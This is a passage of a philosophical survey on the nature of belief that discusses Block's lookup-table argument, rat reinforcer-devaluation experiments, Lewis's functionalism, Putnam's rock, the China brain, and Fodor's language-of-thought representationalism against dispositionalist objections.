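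A program may well be able to exploit regularities in conversation without being intelligent. Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, about two hundred lines long, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it asked what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block suggests that a small set of conversation trees combined with tricks like these might do as well in a test as most people, who get bored and stop paying attention. McDermott answers that nobody had come close to building such a program, and that those who think it possible have to produce one.

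Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument and allows that another objection to the test might succeed. His calculation rules out full memorization but not, for example, a program that recombines what a great many people have written. The visitor has to consider each such alternative separately and look for questions that would make it fail.

### Habits and goals in rats

Psychologists face the same problem with animals, which cannot explain what they are doing. A hungry rat that gets a food pellet whenever it presses a lever soon presses often, and two hypotheses both predict this. The rat may represent pressing as a way to get pellets, and press because it wants one. Or each pellet may have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, so that the rat now presses out of habit without representing the pellet.

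A rat may press a lever to get food pellets or out of habit, and these hypotheses predict different behaviour if the pellets lose their value while the rat is away from the lever. Experimenters usually let the rat eat pellets and then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, until it avoids them. They then return it to the lever and count its presses in "extinction", meaning that no pellets arrive. A rat that presses to get pellets should press less, but a habit should continue unchanged at first. Experimenters withhold the pellets because, if pressing still produced them, the unpleasant food could weaken the habit directly, and both hypotheses would predict a decline.

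Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran two experiments of this kind. Hungry rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated within each session in the second. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned, and a control group an aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group in a test where pressing no longer produced food.

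The control group makes this result informative because both groups had learned to avoid a food, so a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference between them. Adams and Dickinson also found that the two aversions were about equally strong in later tests, in which the rats could again learn to press for food.

Adams found in 1982 that the effect of devaluing a food reward depends on how much practice rats have had pressing a lever for it. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the food was devalued, but rats that had made 500 pressed as much as if it were still good. An observer who had only watched the rats during training might never have suspected that their behaviour was controlled differently.

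Long practice does not always have this effect. The title of Rescorla and Colwill's (1985) paper, *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, states the opposite finding. Devaluation also tends to have a larger effect when faster pressing brings more food than when food becomes available only after unpredictable delays, so that extra presses bring little extra food.

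In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), experimenters trained 20 rats to press one of two levers depending on a signal. Rats given lithium chloride to devalue the pellets came to eat far fewer of them than rats given harmless salt solution. In extinction, when pressing produced no pellets, both groups still chose the right lever for each signal, and devaluation had no detectable effect (*p* > 0.40). Once pressing produced pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less (*p* < 0.001). So these rats disliked the pellets, but this affected their pressing only when pellets arrived. By contrast, in one experiment in *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1, but enhanced by D2, receptor antagonists* (2013), devaluation clearly reduced pressing in extinction (*p* < 0.001) across 64 rats, most of which had received drugs that block dopamine receptors.

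A rat that keeps pressing may not be acting out of habit, however. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats, then tested them when they were less hungry and pressing no longer produced pellets. The reduced hunger had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had already eaten the pellets when they were not hungry. Apparently a rat has to taste the pellets in that state to learn that they are less attractive. Until then, it may press because it still expects to enjoy them. In heavily trained rats, such tasting had an effect only in a final study that gave them more of it, so the earlier negative results could have been mistaken for proof of a habit.

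### When an animal's action deserves an explanation by belief and desire

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria that an action must meet to be explained by a belief and a desire. The desire criterion requires the action to depend on how much the animal currently wants the outcome, which experimenters can test using devaluation in extinction. The belief criterion requires the action to depend on the animal's knowledge that the action causes the outcome. Experimenters can test this by changing what the action causes and seeing whether the animal adjusts.

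If a rat stops pressing a lever after its food pellets have been devalued (made disgusting to it), this alone does not show that it represents pressing as the cause of the pellets. It might avoid the lever only because it associates the lever itself with them. To rule this out, an experimenter can let the rat push a single pole left for one food and right for another, then devalue one of the foods. The pole is associated with both foods, so if the rat avoids only one direction, it must have learned which movement produces which food.

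An action can look purposeful and still fail the belief criterion. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway where the food bowl moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as fast, so a chick had to walk away from the food to reach it. The chicks kept chasing the bowl, which suggests that a chick approaching food is not guided by knowledge of what approaching achieves.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff disputed this interpretation in 1995. The chick might believe that approaching food is the way to get it, but be unable to give up that belief in a few sessions in a very strange world. Animals had no need to evolve the ability to learn that food runs away when they approach it. Failing to revise a belief is different from having none, and people with firm convictions also persist despite contrary evidence. But if the chick would keep approaching food no matter what approaching achieved,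 a fixed tendency to approach would explain its behaviour as well as a belief would.

The criteria also apply to particular actions, not to whole animals. A woman who has just moved her pills to the top drawer may still reach for the second drawer out of habit. Her reach fails the test, but she knows where the pills are and will say so if asked. One insensitive response is therefore poor evidence that a creature lacks a belief, because the belief may show in its other behaviour.

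Passing both tests is not conclusive either. A robot rat controlled by a complete lookup table would pass, because the table would contain entries for every history in which the pellets had made the rat ill or the pole had stopped working. Such a table would be too large to fit in a skull, but a simpler mechanism could also pass. The thought of pressing might call up the thought of a pellet, which might call up disgust and stop the movement. This chain of associations would be sensitive both to what pressing produces and to what the product is worth. Heyes and Dickinson's experiments can distinguish it from a habit, but someone who thinks that beliefs must also combine in inference will want evidence that the rat can use what it knows about the lever in other ways.

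## Belief as a state with a functional role

Functionalists have a particular reason to ask whether the rat can use what it knows in other ways, since they count a belief's effects on other beliefs as part of what makes it a belief. But as Chisholm and Geach noted, what a belief leads someone to do depends on her desires, and vice versa, so defining either state seems to require defining the other first. Lewis's solution was to define all mental states at once.

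### Lewis's method

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explains the method with a detective who reconstructs a murder for the people gathered in a country house. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. His listeners have never heard the names "X", "Y" and "Z" before, but by the end they understand them. X is whoever did the things the detective attributes to X. If the listeners then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they can deduce that X is Plum.

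Lewis treats everyday psychology as a story of this kind, in which the characters are mental states. The story consists of platitudes that everyone knows about what causes these states and what they cause. A very small example has four clauses:

1. Rain in front of a person's open eyes tends to make her see rain.
2. Seeing rain tends to make her believe that it is raining.
3. Getting soaked tends to make her want to stay dry.
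4. If she believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry, she tends to leave the house with an umbrella.

The theory names three mental states: seeing rain, believing that it is raining and wanting to stay dry. Replacing them with variables gives a single claim:

> There are three states, *x*, *y* and *z*, such that rain in front of a person's open eyes tends to cause *x*, *x* tends to cause *y*, getting soaked tends to cause *z*, and *y* and *z* together tend to make her leave the house with an umbrella.

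In symbols, this is ∃*x*∃*y*∃*z* T(*x*, *y*, *z*), where T stands for the whole theory. Philosophers call it the theory's Ramsey sentence. Any three states that make it true "realize" the theory. Someone believes that it is raining if and only if three states realize the theory and she is in the one that takes the place of *y*. This definition mentions eyes, rain and umbrellas, but no mental states.

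It also answers Chisholm and Geach's objection. The fourth clause still involves the desire to stay dry, but only as *z*, and the same sentence specifies what *z* is. Someone who enjoys getting wet may be in *y* without being in *z*, so she can believe that it is raining and still leave her umbrella at home.

The theory need not be exactly right. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, nobody fits his story exactly, but the guests can still work out who Y is. Lewis therefore requires only that some set of states fit the platitudes closely enough, and more closely than any other set. If no set comes close, the mental terms refer to nothing, which is roughly what eliminativists expect.

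Four clauses are far too few, however, because a simple machine could satisfy them without believing anything. An engineer could build a wheeled box with three relays. A camera that detects rain trips the first relay, which trips the second, and a damp sensor trips the third. When the second and third relays are both on, the box rolls out of the house with an umbrella. Block makes the same point in *Troubles with Functionalism* with a toy theory of pain. A machine with artificial skin, a brow that wrinkles and a recording of "ouch" could satisfy that theory without feeling anything.

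A functionalist can reply that the full theory of belief includes much more, such as learning from what others say and drawing conclusions, neither of which the box does. Lewis suggests that belief is one state that relates people to propositions, as temperature relates objects to numbers. The theory can then use general clauses instead of a separate clause for every possible belief. For example, one clause could say that someone who believes that P, and that if P then Q, tends to believe that Q.

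Block also finds a gap in the argument for the method. Suppose that pain is by definition the cause of worry, and worry the effect of pain. It does not follow that pain is by definition the cause of *something*. Likewise, someone could accept all the platitudes about belief and still deny that having states arranged in the pattern they describe is enough to make something a believer. Lewis calls his account of mental terms a working hypothesis, and his one piece of evidence is that many philosophers have found behaviourism plausible, which would make sense if the platitudes were part of what the words mean. This is modest support, so the case for functionalism depends largely on whether it gives credible answers about who believes what.

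### Different realizers for one role

Block uses a vending machine to illustrate how a role can define a state. The machine sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

| Coin | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Gives nothing, goes to state 2 | Gives a Coke, goes to state 1 |
| Dime | Gives a Coke, stays in state 1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel, goes to state 1 |

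The machine is in state 2 when a customer has paid five cents towards the next Coke. The table fully specifies what makes something state 2. Philosophers call the state multiply realizable because a lever in one machine and an electric charge in another could both play this role.

Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, give three reasons to expect that the same mental state can have different physical bases. After an injury early in life, the right side of the brain can take over language from the left. Distantly related animals often evolve similar traits through different physiology, and the same may be true of their psychology. If machines can have mental states, engineers could probably build one that was psychologically like an animal but physically unlike it.

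Different materials can share a physical property, as a piece of wood and a piece of metal at the same temperature share the average energy of their molecules. Block accepts this, but challenges the reader to think of a physical property that all possible versions of the Coke machine have when they are in state 2, and that nothing else has. Anyone who identifies beliefs with one type of physical state has to suggest what such a property might be, though the challenge does not prove that none exists.

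Functionalists disagree about whether a belief is the role or whatever plays it. Lewis identifies it with the realizer, by a short argument:

1. The belief is the state that occupies a certain causal role, by definition.
2. Physiologists discover that a certain neural state occupies this role.
3. So the belief is that neural state.

The guests used the same reasoning to deduce that X was Plum. In the household robot, the state that occupies the role might be a pattern of charge in a memory chip, and Lewis allows that different states may occupy it in different species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* describes his theory as reconciling the motives for functionalism with those for the identity theory, and adds that he called it an identity theory.

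Other functionalists identify the belief with the higher-level property of having some state that plays the role. On this view, the woman and the robot can be in the same state when they both believe the pills are in the second drawer. On Lewis's view, they are in different states, each of which is that belief in its own kind of creature.

The realizer view lets a belief cause behaviour directly. If a belief is instead the property of having some state that plays the role, it is less clear what is left for it to cause. But *Four Challenges to Functionalism* points out that, on the realizer view, the neural state that is in fact the woman's belief might not have been a belief at all, because it could have played a different role. For ordinary members of a kind, the choice between the two views makes no difference to who believes what, because on both views the woman has the belief only if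 something in her plays the role.

### Whether a rock could play every role

Functionalism faces the worry that if almost anything can realize a functional role, everything might. Putnam helped found functionalism, but in 1988 he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine defined only by its states and the rules for moving between them. If he was right, and implementing the right automaton were enough for having a mind, a rock would have a mind.

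Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument. We can compare an automaton that alternates between states A and B with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation from its surroundings keeps changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical condition twice. Let *s*₁ stand for the set of conditions it passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ for the set in the second, and so on up to *s*₇. We can then define *a* as being in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and *b* as being in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆. The rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, matching the automaton's A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input.

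The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* compares this to matching each step of a computation with the next whole number. Anyone could "implement" any program this way, but the matching would only list the computation's steps.

Chalmers objects that implementation depends on what a system *would* do as well as on what it does. If the automaton goes from A to B, the rock must go to *b* whenever it is in *a*, even if the weather is a little different. Putnam has shown only that the rock did so once. The automaton may also have states that never came up between 12:00 and 12:07, and the rock need not have anything that corresponds to the rules for those states.

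This requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Chalmers proves that an object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set meets the requirement for every automaton without inputs. Automata with inputs are harder to implement because the object has to respond differently to different inputs. But an object that already gives the right outputs needs only a dial and a record of all its inputs. Chalmers compares two devices that print zero for every number they receive. One only prints zero, while the other first works out whether the number is prime. With a dial and a record of its inputs, the simple device would count as implementing the prime-testing one. A giant lookup table might then count as implementing any automaton with the same outputs, and functionalism would differ little from behaviourism.

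Chalmers responds by requiring states with parts. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, each total state is a list of components that can vary independently, and the rules specify how each component's next value depends on the others and on the input. A physical system implements one only if it has a separate region for each component and the regions affect one another as the rules require, conditions that a rock does not meet.

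Some false implementations remain possible in principle. Suppose a system has three components, and at each step each component records everything in the other two. The system could then count as implementing almost any three-component automaton, but its records would triple in size at every step. After a hundred steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. No such system could exist for more than a moment, but Chalmers still thinks a good definition should exclude it. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each rule, but does not work out the details.

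Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a limited period every open system implements one particular run of an automaton, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. This would matter if a single run were enough for a mind. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's related worry that blocking a brain connection that is not currently in use does not seem to change what someone is experiencing, though it changes what her brain would do in other circumstances.

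The worry has much less force for belief. Suppose that while the woman is asleep, a surgeon cuts every connection through which her memory of the drawer could affect what she says, infers or does. Everything else that happens in her brain that night could be the same, but it is hard to see how she could still believe that the pills are there. The effects a belief would have are plausibly part of what makes it a belief, whether or not the same is true of experience.

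### Twenty switches and a million rows

Block and Fodor had already argued that beliefs cannot be total states of an automaton. An automaton can be in only one total state at a time, but a person has many beliefs at once. Total states also distinguish mental states too finely. Suppose two people differ only in that one usually says "damn" on stubbing a toe and the other says "darn". Their pains would count as different states. Since each state's identity also depends on which states follow it, the difference would spread until they had no mental states in common. Finally, an automaton has a fixed list of states, but apart from limits of memory, a person could form an unlimited number of beliefs about sums alone.

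These problems suggest that a belief is a state that can stay the same while the rest of the system changes. Suppose the household robot keeps track of twenty objects, each either in its place or out on loan. Twenty switches are enough, one for each object. When a visitor says he has borrowed the scissors, one switch changes and the other nineteen stay as they were. A table that lists what to do in each situation needs a row for every combination, which makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, rows. Block's conversation tree would be larger still, because it has a separate branch for every way the conversation could have gone.

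In the robot, the belief that the scissors are in their place is the setting of one switch. The nearest equivalent in the table is being at any one of the 524,288 rows for situations in which the scissors are in their place. Nothing in the machine corresponds to these rows as a group, though someone could group them and call the group a state, much as Putnam grouped the minutes in the life of the rock. If an engineer cuts the wire between the scissors switch and the robot's speech program, the robot can no longer report where the scissors are, whatever it believes about the other objects. The table has no such wire, so the engineer would have to change the entry about scissors in every row to get the same result.

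A defender of the table might point out that the machine could store the number of its current row as twenty binary digits. If the rows are in random order, no digit has anything to do with the scissors. But someone could order the rows so that each digit corresponds to one object, with the seventh digit, for example, being 1 exactly when the scissors are in their place. The machine would then have a separate part for each object, and a functionalist should accept that the seventh digit has some of the role of a belief. However, there would still be no single process by which information about the scissors changes the digit, or by which the digit affects the answers. Both effects depend on over a million separate entries, which Chalmers's suggested requirement of a uniform mechanism would exclude.

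Functionalists can therefore say more precisely that Block's machine lacks a state that carries information about the pills, stays the same while other states change, and combines with them to produce new ones. This requirement doesn't restrict the state's format or material. Twenty people who each raise or lower a flag could replace the robot's switches. A belief also doesn't have to stay in one place. Many computers move items around in memory and use pointers to keep track of them, and Chalmers concedes that his requirement of a fixed region for each component may be too strict for such computers.

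### Everyday roles and scientific roles

Whether the machine's lack of such states disqualifies it depends on which theory supplies the roles. Block distinguishes commonsense functionalists, such as Lewis, from psychofunctionalists, such as Fodor. The first group takes the roles from everyday knowledge about the mind. The second takes them from scientific psychology, which may include processes that nobody is aware of. The stored table probably fails even by everyday standards, but the two groups disagree about other cases.

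Block's Martians behave like people but have different psychological mechanisms. For example, one species might store many facts and calculate little, while the other does the reverse. Or one might reason from many axioms with few rules of inference, and the other from few axioms with many rules. The Martians fit the everyday platitudes, so a commonsense functionalist says they have beliefs. But they don't fit the scientific psychology of human beings, so a psychofunctionalist who relies on that science must say they have none. Block rejects that conclusion as chauvinist.

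The brain in a vat, which already troubled behaviourists, is harder for commonsense functionalism to handle than for psychofunctionalism. Suppose surgeons connect a patient's brain to new sense organs but to nothing it could move. She presumably still has most of her beliefs, but they no longer have their usual connections to behaviour. A psychofunctionalist can count nerve signals as the inputs and outputs, and these may be normal.

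Sydney Shoemaker suggested that the commonsense view could count such a brain as a believer because it would play the usual roles if someone put it in a suitable body without changing its internal structure. Block finds this promising, but objects that only science can establish what counts as leaving that structure unchanged.

A psychofunctionalist could try to include the Martians by looking for a psychology that covers every creature with a mind. This requires some idea of which creatures to study. Other sciences have started from a rough everyday classification and refined it, and Block allows that psychologists might do the same. If they succeeded, his objection would disappear, but he sees no way to tell in advance whether they would.

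### The robot full of little men

Block's best-known cases are systems that functionalists seem forced to credit with minds. In one, he imagines a body like a person's but with a hollow head. Nerves from the sense organs turn on lights inside the head, and buttons there work the nerves that lead to the muscles. A card on the wall shows the current state. The head contains many little men, each with a single task. One of them waits until the card reads "G" and light 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and changes the card to "M". Together the men carry out a complete machine table for some real person.

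In another version the people of China replace the little men for an hour. They communicate with the body by two-way radio, and satellites display the current state to everyone. Block thinks it is at least initially doubtful that either system has any mental states, especially conscious experiences.

Block considers the objection that the Chinese system would be too slow to have a mind. He replies that people could one day meet intelligent beings who live so slowly that only time-lapse films reveal their conversations. Putnam had tried to exclude systems like the Chinese one by stipulating that nothing can feel pain if it is made of parts that can feel pain. In response, Block imagines tiny people in spaceships who fly about exactly as electrons and protons do. A settler in their part of the universe eats food made of these ships until her body consists mostly of them. Her neurons work just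 as before, so she presumably still thinks and feels.

A functionalist who requires separate states for separate beliefs can also reply that both of Block's systems have a single card, and each man handles one combination of state and input. The robot is therefore organized like a table, however lifelike its behaviour, and it needs a man for every combination. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports an objection by Paul and Patricia Churchland that at least 10^(30,000,000) men would be necessary, not Block's billion. A hundred million independent on-or-off elements have more combinations than that.

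In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson describe a version without this weakness. Each citizen does the job of one neuron, telephoning certain people when certain others have telephoned. The system has as many interacting parts as the brain it copies. In their view, a functionalist can reasonably say that it has beliefs, and it seems mindless only because it is too spread out for people to imagine seeing it as a whole. A thinker the size of a microbe, travelling through a human brain, might see only scattered objects exchanging simple signals and conclude that nothing there was intelligent. Block himself remarks in a footnote that intuition seems to break down when each little man simulates a neuron.

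### Experience and belief

Even people who grant beliefs to the Chinese system may doubt that it feels anything. Block gives a reason to treat belief and experience separately. In his example, a surgeon puts lenses that swap red and green into the eyes of one of two identical twins at birth. Both twins grow up calling grass "green" and fire engines "red", and at twenty-one they are functionally alike. Yet grass may look to one of them as fire engines look to the other. A similar swap of beliefs is harder to imagine. If one person believes that the pills are in the drawer and the scissors are not, and another believes the reverse, they would look in different places for the pills, so it is hard to see how they could be functionally alike. Block concludes that beliefs seem to depend on functional organization in a way that experiences do not.

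Block is therefore more willing to attribute mental states to a robot whose little men copy the mechanisms of human psychology as well as its everyday roles. Every true psychological theory about people would also be true of this robot. For example, if remembering something turned out to be storing a sentence-like object, the robot would remember something when a little man stored that object. He sees no similar reason to attribute pain to the robot, because he doubts that psychology explains what pain feels like.

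The two questions overlap. If the robot copies someone with a headache, it should believe that it has a headache. Block says this belief would be false. Someone who thinks that nobody can be wrong about being in pain would have to say either that the robot is in pain or that it lacks the belief too. But this difficulty affects only beliefs about one's own experience, and gives no reason to doubt that the robot could believe something about a drawer.

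Block raises a further problem that does concern belief. A functional definition mentions inputs and outputs, and he argues that every way of describing them either excludes some creatures with minds or includes things without them. If the inputs and outputs are limb movements or signals in neurons, the definition would exclude a creature that had neither limbs nor neurons and acted by emitting magnetic fields. If the definition only numbers them, as "output 1", "output 2" and so on, it would include things without minds. For example, a rich man might gain control of Bolivia's economy and arrange its debts, credits and growth rates so that they affected one another exactly as his own mental states do. Block treats it as certain that this would not give the economy a mind.

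Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson prefer to describe inputs and outputs by their relation to the world. Rain is an input to the woman, and staying dry under an umbrella is an output, whichever limbs or nerves are involved. A creature that moved umbrellas with magnetic fields could meet this description, but Bolivia's economy could not, since its states have no suitable connection with rain. This seems to avoid both sides of Block's dilemma for any particular belief. A general definition is harder, because creatures elsewhere may have beliefs about things unlike rain and umbrellas. Such a definition would have to require the right connections with whatever a creature's states are *about*, and a functionalist would then need to explain what makes a state about one thing and not another.

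## Belief as a stored representation

Functionalists can leave open what inner structure a belief has, as long as it has the right causes and effects. Fodor thought that a belief is structured like a sentence. On his view, when the woman believes that the pills are in the second drawer, her mind contains symbols for the pills, the drawer and the relation of being in, arranged in a definite order. The symbols belong to an innate "language of thought" rather than to English, so infants and animals can have beliefs too.

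She could have the same mental sentence while only hoping that the pills are in the drawer. The sentence is a belief because of how her mind uses it. Philosophers often express this with a metaphor that Stephen Schiffer introduced in 1981 and Fodor took up. To believe something is to have a sentence with that meaning in one's "belief box", and to want something is to have such a sentence in one's "desire box". A sentence is in the belief box if it interacts with perception, action and other sentences as beliefs typically do.

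On this account, thinking works much as a computer program does:

1. The woman's belief box contains THE PILLS ARE IN THE SECOND DRAWER, and also IF THE PILLS ARE IN THE SECOND DRAWER, THEN OPENING IT GETS ME A PILL.
2. A process finds that the shorter sentence matches the part of the longer one between IF and THEN. It puts the remainder, OPENING IT GETS ME A PILL, in the belief box.
3. Her desire box contains I GET A PILL. Another process matches this with the new belief, and she opens the drawer.

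These processes respond only to the shapes of the symbols, as a lock responds to the shape of a key. Yet the new belief they produce must be true if the old ones are. The theory therefore explains how a physical object can reason without anything inside it having to understand the symbols.

Schwitzgebel calls the full-blooded version of this view "industrial-strength" representationalism. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2025), he identifies four commitments:

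- Presence: in the standard case, someone who believes that P has a representation with the content P somewhere in her mind.
- Discreteness: apart from brief or rare exceptions, the representation is either there or not there.
- Kinematics: rational actions and inferences come about because beliefs and desires interact causally, in virtue of their contents or of some structure that corresponds to those contents.
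- Specificity: each action or inference comes from retrieving some particular representations and not other, closely related ones.

### The argument from systematicity

Fodor's best-known argument for mental sentences is that they explain why anyone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can also think that the mouse sees the tiger. If thoughts are sentences, both thoughts consist of the same three symbols in different orders. If each thought were a single state without parts, someone might be able to have one and not the other. A tourist who learns a language from a phrasebook may likewise know how to say that the waiter has insulted the cook but not that the cook has insulted the waiter.

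Fodor called this feature of thought systematicity. He made a similar argument from productivity, people's ability to think an unlimited number of new thoughts.

Both arguments are about what explains behaviour, since behaviour could be systematic without mental sentences. Block's lookup-table machine would reply sensibly to remarks about tigers seeing mice and about mice seeing tigers, because its programmers wrote replies to both. But nothing in the machine would explain why the two abilities go together, and someone could delete one set of replies without affecting the other.

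Mental sentences alone do not fully explain systematicity either. An engineer could build a system of symbols with an extra rule that allows TIGER only before SEES. Fodor therefore also has to assume that the symbols combine freely, which is a natural assumption about a language.

The argument also doesn't show that beliefs are stored in a language. If the household robot's map can show the pills in the second drawer and the scissors in the top one, it can also show the reverse. So a map is systematic too, at least about places, and the argument shows only that thoughts have parts that can recombine. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, defend representations in several formats. A London taxi driver's knowledge of the streets is probably map-like, and someone who knows what coffee smells like could hardly store this as a sentence. Moore and Botterill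 add that beliefs in these formats can still support inferences, as when we recognise from the sound of a few words that a speaker has a foreign accent.

### What psychologists have found

The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum argue that dispositionalists describe what believers do without explaining it. They think that beliefs follow surprising psychological laws, and that structured representations best explain those laws.

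Jerome Bruner and colleagues asked some people to make a pile of spades and clubs, and others to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. The two piles contain exactly the same cards, but the second group was slower and made more mistakes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who use this experiment as one of their examples, explain that the second instruction leads people to store a representation that contains NOT, which they have to translate whenever they see a spade. A dispositionalist can say that the two beliefs involve different dispositions, one to sort quickly and the other to sort slowly, but that doesn't explain why the dispositions differ.

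They also draw on the theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people find conflicts among their beliefs unpleasant and remove them in whatever way is easiest. In a classic experiment published in 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning 48 pegs a quarter of a turn at a time. They then offered some of the students either one dollar or twenty dollars to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards, an interviewer asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. There were twenty students in each group.

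| Group | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Told the lie for one dollar | +1.35 |
| Told the lie for twenty dollars | −0.05 |
| Did not have to lie | −0.45 |

Festinger's explanation is that the students paid twenty dollars had a good excuse for lying, while those paid one dollar did not and could keep thinking well of themselves only by deciding that the tasks had been quite enjoyable. If rewards made people like what they were doing, the students paid twenty dollars would have given the highest ratings.

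This result suggests that beliefs affect one another because of what they are about, but it does not show that they are sentences. Functionalists expect beliefs to interact, and a liberal dispositionalist such as Schwitzgebel already counts a tendency to revise other beliefs as part of believing something. Daryl Bem also proposed a rival explanation, in which the students felt no conflict but judged their own attitude as an observer might, reasoning that someone who praises a task for only a dollar probably means it.

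Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's evidence from semantic priming bears more directly on the structure of thoughts. In 1971, David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt showed people two strings of letters at a time and asked them to press one key if both were words and another if not. People took 855 milliseconds on average when the words were related, like "bread" and "butter", and 940 milliseconds when they were unrelated. The usual explanation is that activating one stored concept partly activates related ones. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think thoughts are built from these concepts. But a network could produce the same effect without a separate symbol for each concept if it responded to related words with similar patterns of activity.

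Their best evidence for sentence-like structure may be an experiment by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues. People read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". The experimenters then flashed a 3 too briefly for anyone to notice it, and people became quicker to respond to an 8. Flashing an 8 did not speed up responses to a 3. We would expect this if the mind automatically applied the rule in the second step of the pill example, which leads from the IF part to the THEN part but not back again. A simple link between the two numbers might work in both directions, but it could also work mainly in one. Reciting the alphabet, for example, makes it much easier to go from Q to R than from R to Q.

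Structured representations also help explain beliefs about one thing under two names. The woman may believe that there is paracetamol in the drawer but deny that there is any acetaminophen, which is the same drug. A representationalist can say that she has two symbols for the drug and does not know that they stand for the same thing. A dispositionalist can report that she says yes to one question and no to the other, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that this only restates what needs explaining.

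Schwitzgebel answers in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (Schwitzgebel 2022) that explanatory depth is a virtue only if the deep explanation is true. Some inner structures explain why extraverts behave as they do, but there may be no internal switch set to "E", even if positing one would give us an internal cause for their behaviour. Similarly, he accepts that something in the mind explains how people act on their beliefs, but sees little evidence that it is normally a representation with exactly the content of the belief. The experiments seem to support him on this point, since they are evidence of structured states of some kind in particular tasks, not of a stored sentence for each belief.

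### Beliefs without a matching sentence

Dennett gave an example in the 1970s that still troubles representationalists. He heard the designer of a chess program complain that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped predict the rival program's play, because an opponent could count on chasing its queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

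Suppose a chess program scores each position partly by how many squares its pieces can reach. A queen can reach many more squares from the middle of the board than from her starting square, so the program tends to bring her out. The program represents pieces, squares and scores, but its policy of bringing the queen out exists only as an effect of how it uses those representations.

Fodor replied that a content has to be explicitly represented only if it is itself a cause of what the system does. The program's moves come from its scores, so he did not need to find a sentence about the queen. This protects his theory, but he then has to say either that the designer's remark is not literally true or that some beliefs do not cause anything. It is reasonable here to deny that the program has the belief. If it learned that early queen moves lose games, it could not drop this one opinion and keep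 everything else. Somebody would have to change how it scores positions, which would also affect how it plays its other pieces. The tendency therefore looks more like a habit or a style of play than a belief.

Other beliefs that nobody has stored are harder to dismiss. Most people believe that Jakarta is bigger than a breadbox and that wild zebras do not wear overcoats, but very few have ever considered either question. Schwitzgebel's example is Cynthia, who believes that there are a few bottles of beer in her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end. She would immediately agree with any of these claims and be astonished to find it false, but she can't have stored infinitely many sentences.

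Representationalists distinguish core beliefs, which people store explicitly, from tacit beliefs, which they can quickly derive from core ones. For example, Cynthia may have stored only that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the door of the fridge. Since she knows that Lucky Lager is a beer and that four is less than a hundred, she can quickly derive that there is beer in the fridge and that there are fewer than a hundred bottles of Lucky Lager in the door.

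Schwitzgebel objects that stored beliefs would then be the exception, not the standard case that Presence is supposed to describe. Even without the large numbers, Cynthia's beliefs about the beer can differ in the location, price, brand, container and other features they specify. Nine such features with ten possible values each give a billion combinations. Storing even one per cent of them would take ten million sentences about the contents of one fridge.

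The "quickly derivable" criterion also counts too many things as beliefs. A number is divisible by three only if its digits add up to a number divisible by three. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by three, since its digits add up to four. But before doing the sum, most of these people did not believe this about 112 and were only disposed to come to believe it. Every statement also follows logically from a contradiction, so the criterion might count someone with two conflicting core beliefs as tacitly believing everything.

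A representationalist can avoid this last result by counting only the inferences a person would actually make. Hardly anybody who notices a contradiction concludes that the moon is made of cheese. The case of 112 is harder, because people do make that inference. The representationalist might count only inferences that need no deliberate calculation, but any such boundary will be vague. A dispositionalist has the same difficulty, because she has to say how readily someone must agree with a claim to believe it already, but she can at least treat it as a matter of degree.

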